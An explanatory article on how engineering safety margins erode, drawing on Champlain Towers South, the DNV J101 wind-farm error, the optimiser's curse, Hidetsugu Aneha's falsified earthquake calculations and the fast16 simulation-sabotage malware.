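*Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review in the construction magazine ENR of a 2025 book by Michael Greenburg, suggests that the fragmented building process may be as much to blame as the bolts. LeMessurier said he never knew who had done the calculations for the change.

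A *scenario-based margin review* starts from an event instead of a part. The reviewer chooses an event, such as a severe storm, and lists all the effects it would have at the same time, including power cuts and blocked roads. The event can also be slow, such as the years of ageing before the 2021 collapse of Champlain Towers South, a Florida apartment building. The reviewer then lists each part that would have to work to keep people safe, with its margin and the assumption behind that margin.

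The reviewer then looks for anything that appears more than once in the list. If two barriers depend on the same flood height or power supply, the reviewer should treat them as one barrier until someone shows that they can fail separately. The reviewer should estimate the probability that everything fails together only after this check, and then compare it with the probability for the previous version of the design. In the two-barrier example, this comparison would show the 25-fold increase, while separate reviews would show at most two fivefold increases.

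The NIST work is a reason not to assume that all unfavourable effects peak at once. A reviewer can calculate the total twice, first by adding the effects directly and then by combining them as independent errors. As with the tolerance stack-up, a design that is acceptable only under the second calculation needs evidence that the effects are independent.

This kind of review takes longer than working through a checklist, so it makes most sense for events that could kill people. It also depends on someone thinking of the right event. According to Morgenstern, LeMessurier named his confidential account of the Citicorp mistakes "Special Engineering Review of Events Nobody Envisioned". It noted that neither the engineering literature nor university classes usually discussed diagonal winds on ordinary rectangular buildings, so a careful reviewer in 1974 might well have overlooked them too.

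## Why might an eroded margin show only after years in service?

A storm or flood tests a design's margins within hours, but ageing takes years to do so. Cutting much of a design's allowance for ageing can leave its strength almost unchanged on the day it enters service. Most tests on a new product measure only this initial strength, so a product with too little allowance for ageing can pass them all and then wear out early.

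### How much time an allowance buys

The simplest degradation allowance is extra metal for corrosion. The steel rod from the first section needs a diameter of at least 21.4 mm to pass its check. Suppose rust removes 0.01 mm a year all round. A designer who wants the rod to last 50 years adds 0.5 mm all round, for a diameter of 22.4 mm. If the designer adds only 0.25 mm, the rod is just 4% weaker when new, but it reaches the minimum diameter after 25 years instead of 50.

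*Fatigue* is the growth of cracks under repeated loading. Engineers commonly assume that a part's life is inversely proportional to the stress raised to a power, the fatigue exponent, which is about 3 for many welded steel details. With an exponent of 3, 10% more stress divides the life by 1.1³, or about 1.33, so a part meant to last 20 years would last about 15.

*Creep*, or slow stretching, matters most in hot metal and depends strongly on temperature. Engineers often estimate it with the Larson–Miller relation. With the usual constant of 20, a steel pipe that would break after 100,000 hours at 550 °C would break after about 50,000 hours at 560 °C.

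*Concrete cover* is the thickness of concrete between the reinforcing steel and the surface. Salt or carbon dioxide has to get through it before the steel starts to rust. Both spread mainly by diffusion, which takes four times as long to cross twice the distance. If the time to corrosion scales with the square of the cover, reducing the cover by 20%, from 50 mm to 40 mm, leaves 64% of the time (0.8²). Corrosion would then start in, say, year 32 instead of year 50. This assumes uncracked concrete, because water can run straight in through a crack.

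### Why an acceptance test can't verify the allowance

A product must pass an *acceptance test* before the customer takes it over. A common type applies a load somewhat above the working load and checks that nothing breaks or bends permanently. Both rods would pass such a test at 99 kN, although one has half the other's rust allowance.

A load test on new beams can make a design with too little concrete cover look better than one with enough. If two beams have the same outside dimensions, the one with less cover has its steel nearer the surface, where the steel has more leverage against bending. That beam is slightly stronger when new, but its steel will rust sooner. A load test can't check a fatigue allowance either, because it applies one load cycle out of what may be millions.

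An inspector can still measure the rod's diameter and scan the concrete for the depth of the steel to confirm that the builder followed the drawing. But whether the drawing allowed for enough rust depends on the rate of rusting over the next 50 years, which nobody can measure on the first day.

### Champlain Towers South

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of 136 flats on the Atlantic coast at Surfside, Florida, dated from 1981. Much of it collapsed early on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST (2026) examined two dozen possible scenarios and traced the start of the collapse to the pool deck, a street-level concrete slab that rested directly on the columns of the garage below.

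About three weeks before the collapse, the slab most likely broke around the top of one column. Engineers call this *punching shear* because the column appears to punch through the slab. A second slab-column connection failed about a week before the collapse. The slab around the two columns probably sank an inch or two but did not fall, because neighbouring connections took over the load. They weren't strong enough to carry it, and they failed on 24 June. As the deck tore away from the tower, it damaged two joints at the tower's base, and a few minutes later the tower began to fall.

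The deck had lost its margin in stages, some of which lowered its capacity while others raised the demand on it.

| Stage | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Much of the deck fell short of the code | Lower capacity |
| Construction | The builders misplaced the top layer of steel | Lower capacity |
| Landscaping | The deck received heavier and more extensive planters than the drawings showed | Higher demand |
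| Repairs in 1996–97 | Contractors added sand and paving | Higher demand |
| Ageing | The steel corroded | Lower capacity |

NIST hired an experienced structural design firm to independently check the design against both the codes of the time and today's codes. The firm found widespread shortfalls under both, in the slab's bending strength and in its connections to the columns. In some places, the design provided less than half the strength that the code required, which means a utilisation ratio above 2.0.

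The way the slab was built weakened it further. The top layer of steel generally had about 2 inches of concrete above it instead of the ¾ inch on the drawings. Under the square rule, the extra concrete would delay corrosion about sevenfold, but it also meant the steel sat lower in the slab. The top steel resists the bending of the slab over each column, and the lower it sits, the less leverage it has. If the top steel should be 8 inches above the underside (an illustrative figure), lowering it by 1¼ inches removes about 16% of that leverage.

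The top bars near the columns were also 20% to 40% further apart than the drawings required, so the same width of slab contained 17% to 29% less steel. Too few bars passed over the columns. In one example, the drawings called for four bars in each direction and the investigators found two.

These weaknesses account for most of the lost margin, but all of them existed decades before 2021. NIST looked for a trigger that year and found no specific event. It concluded that the final factor was most likely corrosion, which porous concrete, leaking cracks and ineffective waterproofing had made worse. The thick cover therefore gave much less protection than the square rule would suggest.

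A university laboratory built eight full-scale replicas of the connections to measure how corrosion affects them. Each had part of a column and a piece of slab 10 feet 6 inches square, made with stone from the source that had probably supplied the original concrete. The researchers corroded the top steel in some of the replicas with a saltwater bath and electrodes, then loaded all eight with hydraulic jacks until they failed. The results, along with published tests by others, showed that moderate corrosion can significantly reduce a connection's capacity. NIST used the tests to help estimate capacity, and a detailed computer model to estimate demand.

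The evidence about corrosion is weaker than the evidence about the design. Anyone with the drawings can repeat the strength calculations, but the investigators recovered few of the bars from the most critical connections. The bars they did recover ranged from almost clean to badly corroded, and some from near those connections had moderate to high corrosion. The case for corrosion therefore rests partly on ruling out other causes. Concrete under very high stress can also fail after a delay with no added load. NIST thinks this can't explain a delay of decades, though it may help explain why the collapse happened on that particular day.

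Champlain Towers South, whose design was below code, is good evidence that a structure with very little margin can stand for 40 years, and that later loads and ageing can use up what is left. It is not an example of a design that lost its margin while passing every check, because a competent check of the calculations should have rejected it before construction. NIST also reports no sabotage.

NIST was still writing its full report, with detailed analysis and recommendations, although Associated Press' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026) calls the June findings a final report. In *Structural Building Codes and Standards Developers Respond to Champlain Towers South Collapse*, Foreman, Estrich and Lane (2026) expected the full report later in 2026. It had apparently not appeared by mid-November, when the newest item on NIST's *Building damage and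 repair* page was a September update on its investigations. NIST is confident in the June findings but says details could change if new evidence emerges.

### An honest error in a standard

The designers of Champlain Towers South didn't follow their code, whereas the designers of several offshore wind farms followed a code that was wrong.

Many offshore turbines stand on a *monopile*, a large steel tube driven into the seabed. A steel cylinder called a transition piece connects the monopile to the tower. Grout, a cement-based filling, joins the two steel pieces and is supposed to stop the cylinder from sliding down the monopile. The grout's grip depends partly on small irregularities in the steel's surface.

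J101, a standard from the Norwegian certification body DNV, contained a formula for the strength of this connection. The standard's value for the height of the irregularities was wrong by a factor of about ten, according to *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*, the law firm Hill Dickinson's summary of the resulting court case. Designers who used the standard greatly overestimated the weight that the grout could hold.

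The contractor MT Højgaard used J101 for the foundations of Robin Rigg, two wind farms in the Solway Firth. According to Mondaq's *Gone with the wind*, DNV found the error in September 2009 and alerted the industry, and the transition pieces at Robin Rigg began to slip in April 2010. offshoreWIND.biz's *E.ON Wins Robin Rigg Dispute Against MT Højgaard* reports that the same error affected Horns Rev 1, Egmond aan Zee and other wind farms.

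DNV found the error in a review that it began after reports of support failures at completed installations, according to ENR's *Conical designs could ease wind turbine failures*. The warning still came early enough for the designers of one wind farm, Sheringham, to alter the monopiles during fabrication.

According to DNV in OE Digital's *New solutions for grouted connections*, J101 and other standards for similar connections also failed to account properly for some effects of scale. Grouted connections in older types of offshore structure mainly joined small piles under large forces along their length, whereas a turbine's monopile is wide and mostly has to resist bending. Someone checking a flawed design against J101 would have passed it, and a second designer using J101 would probably have made the same mistake.

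The connections were weaker from the start than their designers believed, so the problem was not that the designers had allowed too little for ageing. The case is relevant because the first clear evidence of the weakness came from turbines in service, after the industry had built several wind farms using the same formula.

### What delay does to detection and accountability

The Robin Rigg fault surfaced soon after completion, when the contract and the standard were still available and both companies were still in business. Even so, the dispute over the €26.25 million repair bill lasted until 2017, when the UK Supreme Court decided *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*. The contractor had followed the standard, J101, without negligence, but the court held it liable because the contract also required a design that would last 20 years. The contract treated its technical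 requirements, including J101, as a minimum and left the contractor to work out where the design needed to be more rigorous.

After 40 years, it was much harder to find out why the steel at Champlain Towers South differed from the drawings. The companies that designed and built it no longer exist, according to the Associated Press. Records of whether the engineer approved the changes to the steel, or whether inspectors saw them, are not available. NIST can describe the differences, but the surviving records don't show whether anyone chose to make them. A judge approved a settlement of more than $1 billion for the victims and their families, but it did not establish whether the changes were deliberate.

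When a failure comes years later, it also has more possible causes. The investigators had to consider hurricanes, sinkholes, work on the roof and vibration that residents had felt during construction of a tower next door. To rule out the vibration, they studied the soil, obtained records from instruments near the building's south wall and ran computer simulations. If the deck had failed in 1982, they would have had fewer causes to rule out.

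A slow fault in a mass-produced part also reaches more copies before the first failure. If a factory makes 1,000 of a part each year and the first one breaks after 15 years, about 15,000 may already have the same weakness. But the owners have had 15 years to find it.

### Inspection and monitoring

*In-service inspection* means examining a product at intervals during its life. Foreman and colleagues explain that a rule dating from 1975 required buildings such as Champlain Towers South to have a structural inspection when they reached 40 years. After the building collapsed, Florida passed laws that require inspections of condominium buildings of three or more storeys at 30 years, or at 25 if they are within three miles of the coast, and every ten years after that.

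The timing of an inspection matters more when a margin is smaller than people think. In the earlier concrete example, an inspection at 40 years would come ten years before corrosion starts if the cover is 50 mm, but eight years after it starts if the cover is 40 mm. A visual inspection can find cracks and rust stains, but not steel that sits an inch too low inside sound concrete.

Inspection helps only if someone acts on the results. A 2018 survey of Champlain Towers South found deterioration and cracking that needed structural repair, but the owners' association did not make the repairs promptly, partly for lack of money. The building was undergoing its 40-year review when it collapsed, according to FOX 13 News' *Surfside condo collapse* (2026).

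*Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a more recent example. In July 2025, a contractor found that the wall of a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, was thinner than the safe minimum, and judged the tank unfit for continued service unless the problem was corrected. The company kept using the tank without repairing the wall. Ten months later the tank failed, killing 11 people. Federal investigators have not yet said what caused the failure, but the contractor had found a serious danger in time for the company to act.

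*Monitoring* uses sensors to measure a structure continuously. At Champlain Towers South, a gate on the deck jammed about three weeks before the collapse, after one side had dropped by less than half an inch. Two weeks later it jammed again, with a drop of about an inch. Sensors that tracked the level of the slab could have recorded this movement, and an engineer who understood it might have ordered people out. Someone would have had to decide beforehand how much movement was too much. A part that breaks suddenly may also give no such warning.

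### Testing for age before service

*Accelerated ageing tests* are meant to reproduce years of wear before a product goes into use, as the saltwater bath did for the replicas. For fatigue, engineers can raise the stress. Suppose a part must survive 100 million load cycles. At ten cycles a second, the test would take about 116 days. Doubling the stress, with a fatigue exponent of 3, would use up the same amount of life in one-eighth as many cycles, which would take about two weeks.

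The result is accurate only if the exponent is. If the engineers assume 5 when the correct value is 3, they will read the same two-week test as proof of 400 million cycles, four times too many. A reviewer should ask for the data behind the exponent.

A test may also be too small to show how a full-size structure will behave. DNV's *Early Age Cycling of grouted connections* discusses what happens when waves move a turbine's foundation while the grout is still setting. Existing assessments of this effect rely largely on small-scale tests, which may not apply to the larger turbines the industry now builds.

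### Ageing analyses in nuclear licence renewal

American nuclear operators must revisit old assumptions about ageing when they apply to renew a reactor's licence. The NRC first licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the licence for up to 20 years at a time. The renewal rule, 10 CFR Part 54, requires operators to list their *time-limited ageing analyses*, which are safety calculations based on an assumed period of operation. One example is a fatigue calculation based on how often a pipe will heat up and cool down in 40 years. For each analysis, the operator must show that the original result still holds for the longer period, extend the calculation to cover that period, or show that it will manage the ageing adequately, for instance through inspections.

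The rule applies to existing plants, but a reviewer can ask for a similar list before accepting a new design. The list would include every calculation that depends on a service life, a corrosion rate, a number of load cycles or an operating temperature, with the source of each figure. Later inspectors could then compare the assumptions with their measurements. For example, the designer of the tank's rod may have assumed that it would lose 0.01 mm a year, so that its 0.5 mm allowance would last 50 years. If an inspector finds that the rod has lost 0.1 mm after five years, the allowance will last only 25 years at that rate, and the owner has 20 years left to replace the rod.

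## How does ordinary optimisation remove margin?

Engineers often remove margin for good reasons, such as making a product cheaper, lighter or less carbon-intensive to produce. They use software to find material that the design can do without. Reviewers need to know what this honest removal looks like, because it also leaves a design that passes every check with less margin than before.

### How much spare strength there is to remove

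Moynihan and Allwood found low ratios in British steel-framed buildings, averaging 0.40. The ratios were low mainly because engineers repeated a few beam sizes. In this practice, called *rationalisation*, they size the most heavily loaded beam in a group and use the same section for the others. In a typical building, the five most common sections made up about three-quarters of the beams.

Steel beams come in fixed sizes, and each size has on average 85% of the capacity of the next size up, so even careful selection would give an average ratio of about 0.9. The one building that reached this figure had only 35 beams in the analysis. Its engineer said there had been time to design it thoroughly and there were no late changes.

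The average of 0.40 excludes more than a tenth of the beams that Moynihan and Allwood collected. These beams came out above 1.0, and Moynihan and Allwood assumed that someone had later corrected them. That assumption may well be right, but the high values suggest that the spare strength in other beams could sometimes be compensating for mistakes.

Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2018), in *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases*, recalculated the floor beams of 27 buildings and found that 36% of the steel was unused. They doubt that rationalisation (repeating the same sections across a design) is the cause, because none of their four measures of repetition correlated with a design's average utilisation ratio. Fabricators also told them that the discount for ordering similar sections is small.

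Instead, they point to a peak in the ratios at about 0.8, with very few beams above it. They conclude that engineers keep a reserve in case requirements change during the project. The four measures are crude, and 27 buildings is a small sample, so rationalisation may still matter. But it would not explain the peak, because the most heavily loaded beam in each group should still be close to 1.0.

The reason for surplus strength matters to anyone removing it. Strength left over from using the same beam size across a floor is mostly excess, but strength reserved for late changes is a buffer until the design is final.

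Engineers don't seem to avoid a utilisation ratio (demand divided by capacity) of 1.0 on principle. In *Minimising energy in construction*, Orr, Drewniok and colleagues asked practitioners what capacity they would give a made-to-order beam with a factored demand of 200 units. The median answer was 210, a ratio of 0.95. People who answer a survey about material efficiency may care more about it than most, but the gap between 0.95 and the ratios in real buildings is large.

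Software narrows the gap. In the 27 buildings, beams designed with a computer model of the whole frame had an average ratio of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the other beams, which engineers had mostly sized by hand. Part of the difference may come from the type of building, since all the computer-designed buildings were educational and most of the others were commercial.

More recently, Gillott, Davison and Densley Tingley (2025), in *Reserve capacity and vertical extension potential in steel framed buildings*, modelled a column in each of 11,252 hypothetical office frames. A program chose the lightest standard column that met the Eurocodes under various design habits. It then calculated how much more load the column could take if an engineer reassessed it using every reduction the code allows.

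| How the program sized the column | Median reserve |
|---|---|
| With every permitted load reduction | 10% |
| Without the optional reductions for combined loads | 15% |
| With heavier floor loads than the code recommends | 24% |
| Without the reductions for large floors and many storeys | 28% |
| With the ratio limited to 0.8 | 36% |

Every row complies with the code, and honest engineers could choose any of them. Moving from the last row to the first would remove roughly a fifth of the column's capacity.

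### Reasons to go closer to 1.0

Saving weight is an obvious reason to remove material from anything that moves, and it also matters in buildings, where lighter floors need lighter columns and smaller foundations. Cost is a less reliable reason, because labour and delays can cost more than steel. *Rationalisation versus optimisation* (Poole, 2020) describes a project where all the material cost about as much as the finished building would earn in one month.

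More recently, engineers have also come under pressure to cut carbon. British structural engineers declared a climate emergency in 2019, and more than 170 signatories committed to reducing waste in their designs. *Best Practice for Designing Low Embodied Carbon Steel Buildings* (Balan, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a guide sponsored by the British steelwork contractors' association, recommends utilisation ratios "as close to 1.0 as possible".

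Their guide also recommends using the lower loads that the code permits. Designers often assume 5 kN per square metre for office floors, although the British rules require only 2.5 above ground level. Weighing the movable partitions can halve the traditional allowance for them. An optional way of combining loads lowers the total by 4% in one worked example. However, Balan and colleagues advise against going below the code's floor loads, because code writers calibrated the reliability of the whole system around them.

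They argue that a ratio of 1.0 is safe because the partial factors already provide the required reliability. This is roughly true on average (see the section on code checks), but designs at the minimum vary widely and the factors don't cover gross errors. Poole accepts that engineers keep spare capacity partly to guard against errors, but calls this circular because contractors who know about the spare capacity have less reason to get things right. That may be true, but removing spare capacity from one design won't make its builders more careful.

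A high ratio doesn't always mean that a part is close to breaking. Orr and colleagues report that limits on sagging or vibration, rather than strength, governed 63% of the beams in the study of 27 buildings. A beam might have a ratio of 0.98 for sagging but only 0.6 for strength, so a reviewer should ask which check produced the ratio.

Some of the largest savings don't require thinner margins. In *Good early stage design decisions can halve embodied CO2*, Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2021) compared real designs with computer-generated alternatives and found that a better column layout and floor type could cut a typical frame's carbon by 40% to 60% and its cost by 10% to 20%. Sizing the steel members more accurately would save only about 12% of the steel. An engineer trying to save carbon would normally start with the layout, unless the client had already fixed it.

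### The optimiser's curse

Optimisation can also remove margin that nobody meant to give up. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect its actual value to be lower than the estimate. This is true even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest one probably includes a favourable error.

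Suppose an optimiser compares 100 brackets with the same weight and the same true strength. Its model is right on average, but its strength estimate for each bracket has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The optimiser picks the bracket with the highest calculated strength, which is the one the model overestimates most. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that overestimate will average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5%.

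| Equally good candidates | Average overrating, in standard deviations | With a 5% model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16% |

If an engineer then trims the winning bracket until it just passes, its true strength will be about 11% below the calculated value. A part with a calculated factor of safety of 1.41, like the smallest permissible rod in the first section, would have a true factor of about 1.26.

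The overrating is smaller if some candidates really are better. Suppose the brackets' true strengths also vary, with a standard deviation of 5%. The winner of 100 will then look about 18% stronger than the average bracket but will really be about 9% stronger, so half of the apparent improvement is an error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) reports that the overrating shrinks as the options' true values spread apart, but more slowly than they first calculated. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations instead of the 0.22 they had printed.

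Errors that all the candidates share don't add to the curse. If the model assumes steel that is 5% too strong for every bracket, that error overrates them all by 5%, including the winner. Many optimisers compare thousands of nearly identical shapes, which share most of their errors, so the table would exaggerate the effect for those optimisers.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what we already knew about the options. In the example where the brackets really differ, this halves the winner's apparent lead over the average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is a fair question for a new kind of part. A reviewer can instead ask for the winner to be checked with a test or model that wasn't used to select it. If the errors in this check are independent of the first model's, they are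 as likely to understate the winner's performance as to overstate it.

### Why optimised structures can be sensitive to imperfections

The classic work on this problem concerns *buckling*, in which a part under compression suddenly bends or crumples sideways. Thin cylinders had long puzzled engineers by buckling far below the load that theory predicted. In his 1945 doctoral thesis, the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter showed how tiny departures from the perfect shape could cause this.

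For a cylinder squeezed from its ends, with shallow ripples along its length that match its natural buckling pattern, Koiter's theory gives approximately:

(1 − λ)² = 2.5 δλ

Here δ is the depth of the ripples divided by the thickness of the wall, and λ is the buckling load as a fraction of the load for a perfect cylinder. If δ is 0.2, λ is 0.5, so ripples 1 mm deep in a 5 mm wall can halve the buckling load. To allow for this, NASA's design guidance from the 1960s let designers count on only about a third of the theoretical load if the radius was 500 times the wall thickness.

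Most ordinary columns are much less sensitive, but optimisation can make them more so. A hollow square column made from thin steel plate, for example, can buckle by bowing along its whole length or by rippling locally in its walls. Using the same amount of steel to make a wider box with thinner walls increases its resistance to bowing but reduces its resistance to rippling. An optimiser that models the column as perfect will tend to choose the width at which both happen at the same load, because in that model extra resistance to only one of them doesn't increase the load the column can carry.

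A real column is slightly bent and has slightly uneven walls. As the load rises, the wall on the inside of the bend carries more than its share and starts to ripple early. Rippling reduces the wall's stiffness to about half or less, so the column bows further and puts still more load on that wall. The column can then fail well below the load calculated for either kind of buckling alone. Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned about this in their 1974 paper "Dangers of structural optimization".

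The rules for standard columns already allow for normal imperfections, so an optimiser that follows them will too. The danger is greater with unusual shapes, especially if the optimiser's model assumes perfect geometry. A reviewer can ask for a repeat analysis with the largest dents and bends that the drawings permit. If a small imperfection causes a large loss of strength, the design needs more margin than its ratio suggests.

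### What honest optimisation should also show

We should expect any optimiser that is pushed hard to shrink margins rather than enlarge them. An optimiser that minimises weight removes any surplus strength that its constraints don't protect. It also tends to select designs whose strength has been overestimated. If nearly every margin has shrunk, a reviewer therefore has good reason to check the design, but little evidence of sabotage.

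Honest optimisation should also produce a gain for each reduction, and someone should be able to give a reason for the reduction. Poole's main example is a long-span steel roof built in 2019 with 2,500 tonnes of primary steelwork. Its average ratio was 0.56 because the engineers had repeated a small number of sections to speed up construction. After the roof was finished, Poole and colleagues redesigned it on paper, sizing more of the members for the forces they would carry.

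The redesign raised the average ratio by 0.30 and saved about 34% of the steel, which cut carbon dioxide emissions by almost 1,500 tonnes. The steelwork contractor said the redesign would have had little effect on the construction schedule. The team also considered lowering the partial factor for the steel's own weight and relaxing the limits on sagging, but kept to the code.

An honest optimiser will also leave some margin in place, because removing it can cost more than it saves. Poole points out that joining different sizes of steel in a truss member under tension takes extra packing and time. Balan and colleagues note that a heavier beam can be cheaper than a light one with reinforced joints. A reviewer would have to look for an explanation other than ordinary optimisation for a reduction that saved nothing.

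Software can report what a reduction in margin saves, but a person usually has to explain why the margin was there. Suppose an optimiser replaces a beam with a lighter one and reports that the utilisation ratio has risen from 0.80 to 0.98, saving 200 kg of steel. If the original engineer kept the ratio at 0.80 in case the client asked for heavier floor loads, the saving is reasonable only once the client has confirmed that the loads are final. The reviewer has to ask about this because the optimiser's report wouldn't normally include it.

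## Have designs been weakened on purpose, and how was it found?

Some designers have removed strength that they knew a structure needed. In the best-documented case, the Japanese architect Hidetsugu Aneha falsified the earthquake calculations for 99 buildings. He wanted more work and wasn't trying to make the buildings more likely to fail, so even this case isn't deliberate erosion in the strict sense. It is still good evidence of how a knowingly weakened design can get through review.

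### The Aneha case

Aneha ran a small firm near Tokyo that calculated how much reinforcing steel a building needed to survive an earthquake. In the Los Angeles Times article *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*, he admits to specifying bars that were too thin and too few. He then falsified the calculations so that the designs appeared to meet the building code.

Some of the buildings had only about a quarter to a third of the required strength (a utilisation ratio of 3 to 4). Others were closer to the requirement. A December 2005 list from the ministry, MLIT's *構造計算書偽造物件*, gives the figures 0.73 and 0.56 for two blocks of flats. These appear to be actual strength divided by required strength, which would mean utilisation ratios of about 1.4 and 1.8.

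Any competent recalculation should have caught errors this large, but reviewers approved the designs for years. Local governments had checked all building plans until a 1998 law change let private companies do it too. By 2005, the companies did about half of the checking. Architects could choose which company checked their plans, and the companies competed on speed. The Japan Times Weekly's *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* (2005) reports that the calculations for a ten-storey building could run to 200 or 300 pages, and that an official at one company said it was impossible to check them all. The head of a trade association told the Los Angeles Times that "nobody ever thought engineers would fake the figures".

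One of these companies, eHomes, found the falsification in an internal audit of its approvals. The news broke on 17 November 2005, before a major earthquake had tested the buildings, and Aneha confessed the next day. An eHomes official said the falsification had been too skilful for normal screening to detect, while Aneha said an ordinary check would have stopped him, but each had an interest in blaming the other. Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because a city government had also approved one of the falsified designs in 1998, according to The Japan Times' *toll in quake proofing scandal at 88 buildings* (2005).

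The number of known cases rose for months. MLIT's *姉歯元建築士及び姉歯物件に関係していた業者の関与した物件等に係る調査の状況（関係者別）* gives a later count, made when none of Aneha's buildings was still under investigation.

| Result | Buildings |
|---|---|
| Falsified calculations | 99 |
| Honest error by another firm | 1 |
| No falsification | 90 |
| Cancelled or untraceable | 15 |
| Total involving Aneha | 205 |

About half of the buildings that officials could check showed no falsification, so a spot check of one building chosen at random would have had nearly an even chance of finding nothing. The odds depended on the year the building was approved. A ministry table of approval dates, MLIT's *姉歯元建築士及び姉歯物件に関係していた業者の関与した物件の建築確認日（当初）について*, lists falsified calculations for one of Aneha's 11 buildings approved in 1997, 23 of 31 in 2003 and 11 of 12 in 2005. This fits his account that he began falsifying to get more work and then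 received more orders.

### Less steel, but within the law

Aneha told government officials that three construction companies had ordered him to use less steel or lose their business. The head of one company admitted to lawmakers that he had asked for fewer bars, but said he only "meant within the boundary of the law".

He may have been protecting himself. But the ministry checked 536 other buildings by companies connected with Aneha's projects and found falsified calculations in three and honest errors in five. That suggests the companies did not routinely get falsified designs from other engineers, though it doesn't show what this contractor meant.

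If Aneha had removed margin only down to the code minimum, as the contractor described, there would have been no scandal. A building with a utilisation ratio of 0.80 can lose 20% of its capacity and still pass, so the eHomes audit and anyone who repeated the calculations would have found that it complied with the code. Recalculation exposed Aneha because he went below the code, so it would not expose a designer who kept to the minimum.

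Lawful reductions in safety margins can matter a great deal in an earthquake. *Improving Earthquake Resistance to Expand Demand* (Tokyo Foundation, 2009) reports Keio University estimates for two-storey wooden houses. Japan's legal minimum is earthquake-resistance grade 1, and grades 2 and 3 are stronger.

| Grade | Chance of collapse in very strong shaking (upper 6) | Chance of collapse in the strongest shaking (7) |
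|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 3.5% |

Lowering a house's design from grade 2 to grade 1 would make collapse about 12 times more likely in the weaker earthquake and three and a half times more likely in the stronger one, but the house would still be legal. The saving would be small, because grade 2 adds only 1% to 3% to the cost of construction. These estimates are for wooden houses, so the figures for Aneha's concrete buildings would be different.

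### What Japan's audits and new rules could catch

The scandal raised the question of how many other designers had done the same. NILIM, the Japanese government's research institute for land and infrastructure, helped check the calculations for 103 buildings that private companies had approved and 389 blocks of flats and other buildings from around the country. The checkers chose buildings with relatively demanding design conditions, studied the documents and repeated the calculations.

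They judged that only about 1% of the buildings were not earthquake resistant. But they also found errors in the calculations for about 24% of the first group and 13% of the second, even where the buildings were strong enough. Most of these errors came from calculation models that did not match the real building, in matters the rules left to the designer's judgement.

Those error rates make bad intent harder to recognise. If roughly one design in six contains this kind of error by accident, finding such an error in a particular design is only weak evidence that it was deliberate.

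Parliament changed the law, and from 2007 buildings above a certain height needed a second structural review. The government also created a separate qualification for structural designers and a certification system for calculation software meant to prevent falsification. Officials rewrote the technical rules to leave less room for doubtful judgements and began periodically recalculating a sample of designs. The reform plan MLIT described in 2006 also called for keeping drawings and documents longer, which would help investigators when a building fails decades later.

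According to the Tokyo Foundation, the reform put approvals far behind schedule and caused large losses in the construction and property industries. The foundation expected the new system to prevent another scandal of the same type, but criticised it for still checking only minimum standards. It also feared that stricter checks would strengthen the public's belief that a building at the minimum must be safe. The second review therefore addresses falsified calculations like Aneha's, but not designs cut to the legal minimum, which is what the contractor said he had asked for.

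False data from someone other than the designer can also mislead a second reviewer. NILIM describes a case, discovered in 2007, in which a manufacturer of fireproof materials submitted fraudulent samples for official tests. In cases that emerged in 2015 and 2018, manufacturers' staff had rewritten test data for the rubber bearings and oil dampers that protect buildings from earthquakes. An engineer who used the certified values for these products could get the wrong answer even if every calculation was correct.

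Staff at a piling company also misused records meant to confirm that a building's foundation piles reached firm ground. The case began in 2015, when the building appeared to be sinking, and investigators found the misuse only when they checked whether the building was safe.

### When the software gives a false answer

Recalculation also depends on the software working correctly. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne reported that malware from about 2005, called fast16, was built to alter the results of engineering simulations. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* quotes the company's warning that "small but systematic errors" in such calculations could degrade engineered systems over time. SentinelOne did not yet know which programs fast16 was meant to affect, but its candidates included a Chinese program widely used to design buildings.

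A month later, another security company, Symantec, concluded in *Fast16* that the malware was built for a narrower purpose, to interfere with simulations of nuclear weapons. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, it made successful simulated tests look like failures so that engineers would waste time on a problem that did not exist. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, believes the target was Iran and very much doubts that the false results ever reached real equipment.

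In the use that Symantec identified, fast16 made a design look worse than it was, whereas someone hiding an eroded margin would want it to look better. It is therefore not a known case of a weakened design. The case still matters to reviewers because the computer could have given engineers false results even if their data and reasoning were sound.

The usual remedy is to repeat the calculation on another computer. According to SentinelOne's report, quoted in Paganini's *Fast16* (2026), this sort of sabotage "would be foiled by verifying calculations on a separate system". But fast16 could copy itself to other computers on the same network, which would then have given the same false result. Two matching results from one office may therefore be no more reliable than one, as with two wind farm designs that both relied on J101.

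An engineer can check the computer's 135 kN for the tank's rod by multiplying 491 by 275 on paper. A complicated structure needs either a physical test or a check that doesn't use the first calculation's software or network.

The purpose of fast16 took more than 20 years to become public. The name appeared in a tool from the US National Security Agency that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. A SentinelOne researcher found a copy of the malware in 2019, but could not work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. Nobody knows whether the engineers it targeted ever found it. Symantec's researchers think the engineers may have blamed their simulation program, because the malware's makers kept adding support for different versions of the program, as if the engineers were switching between them.

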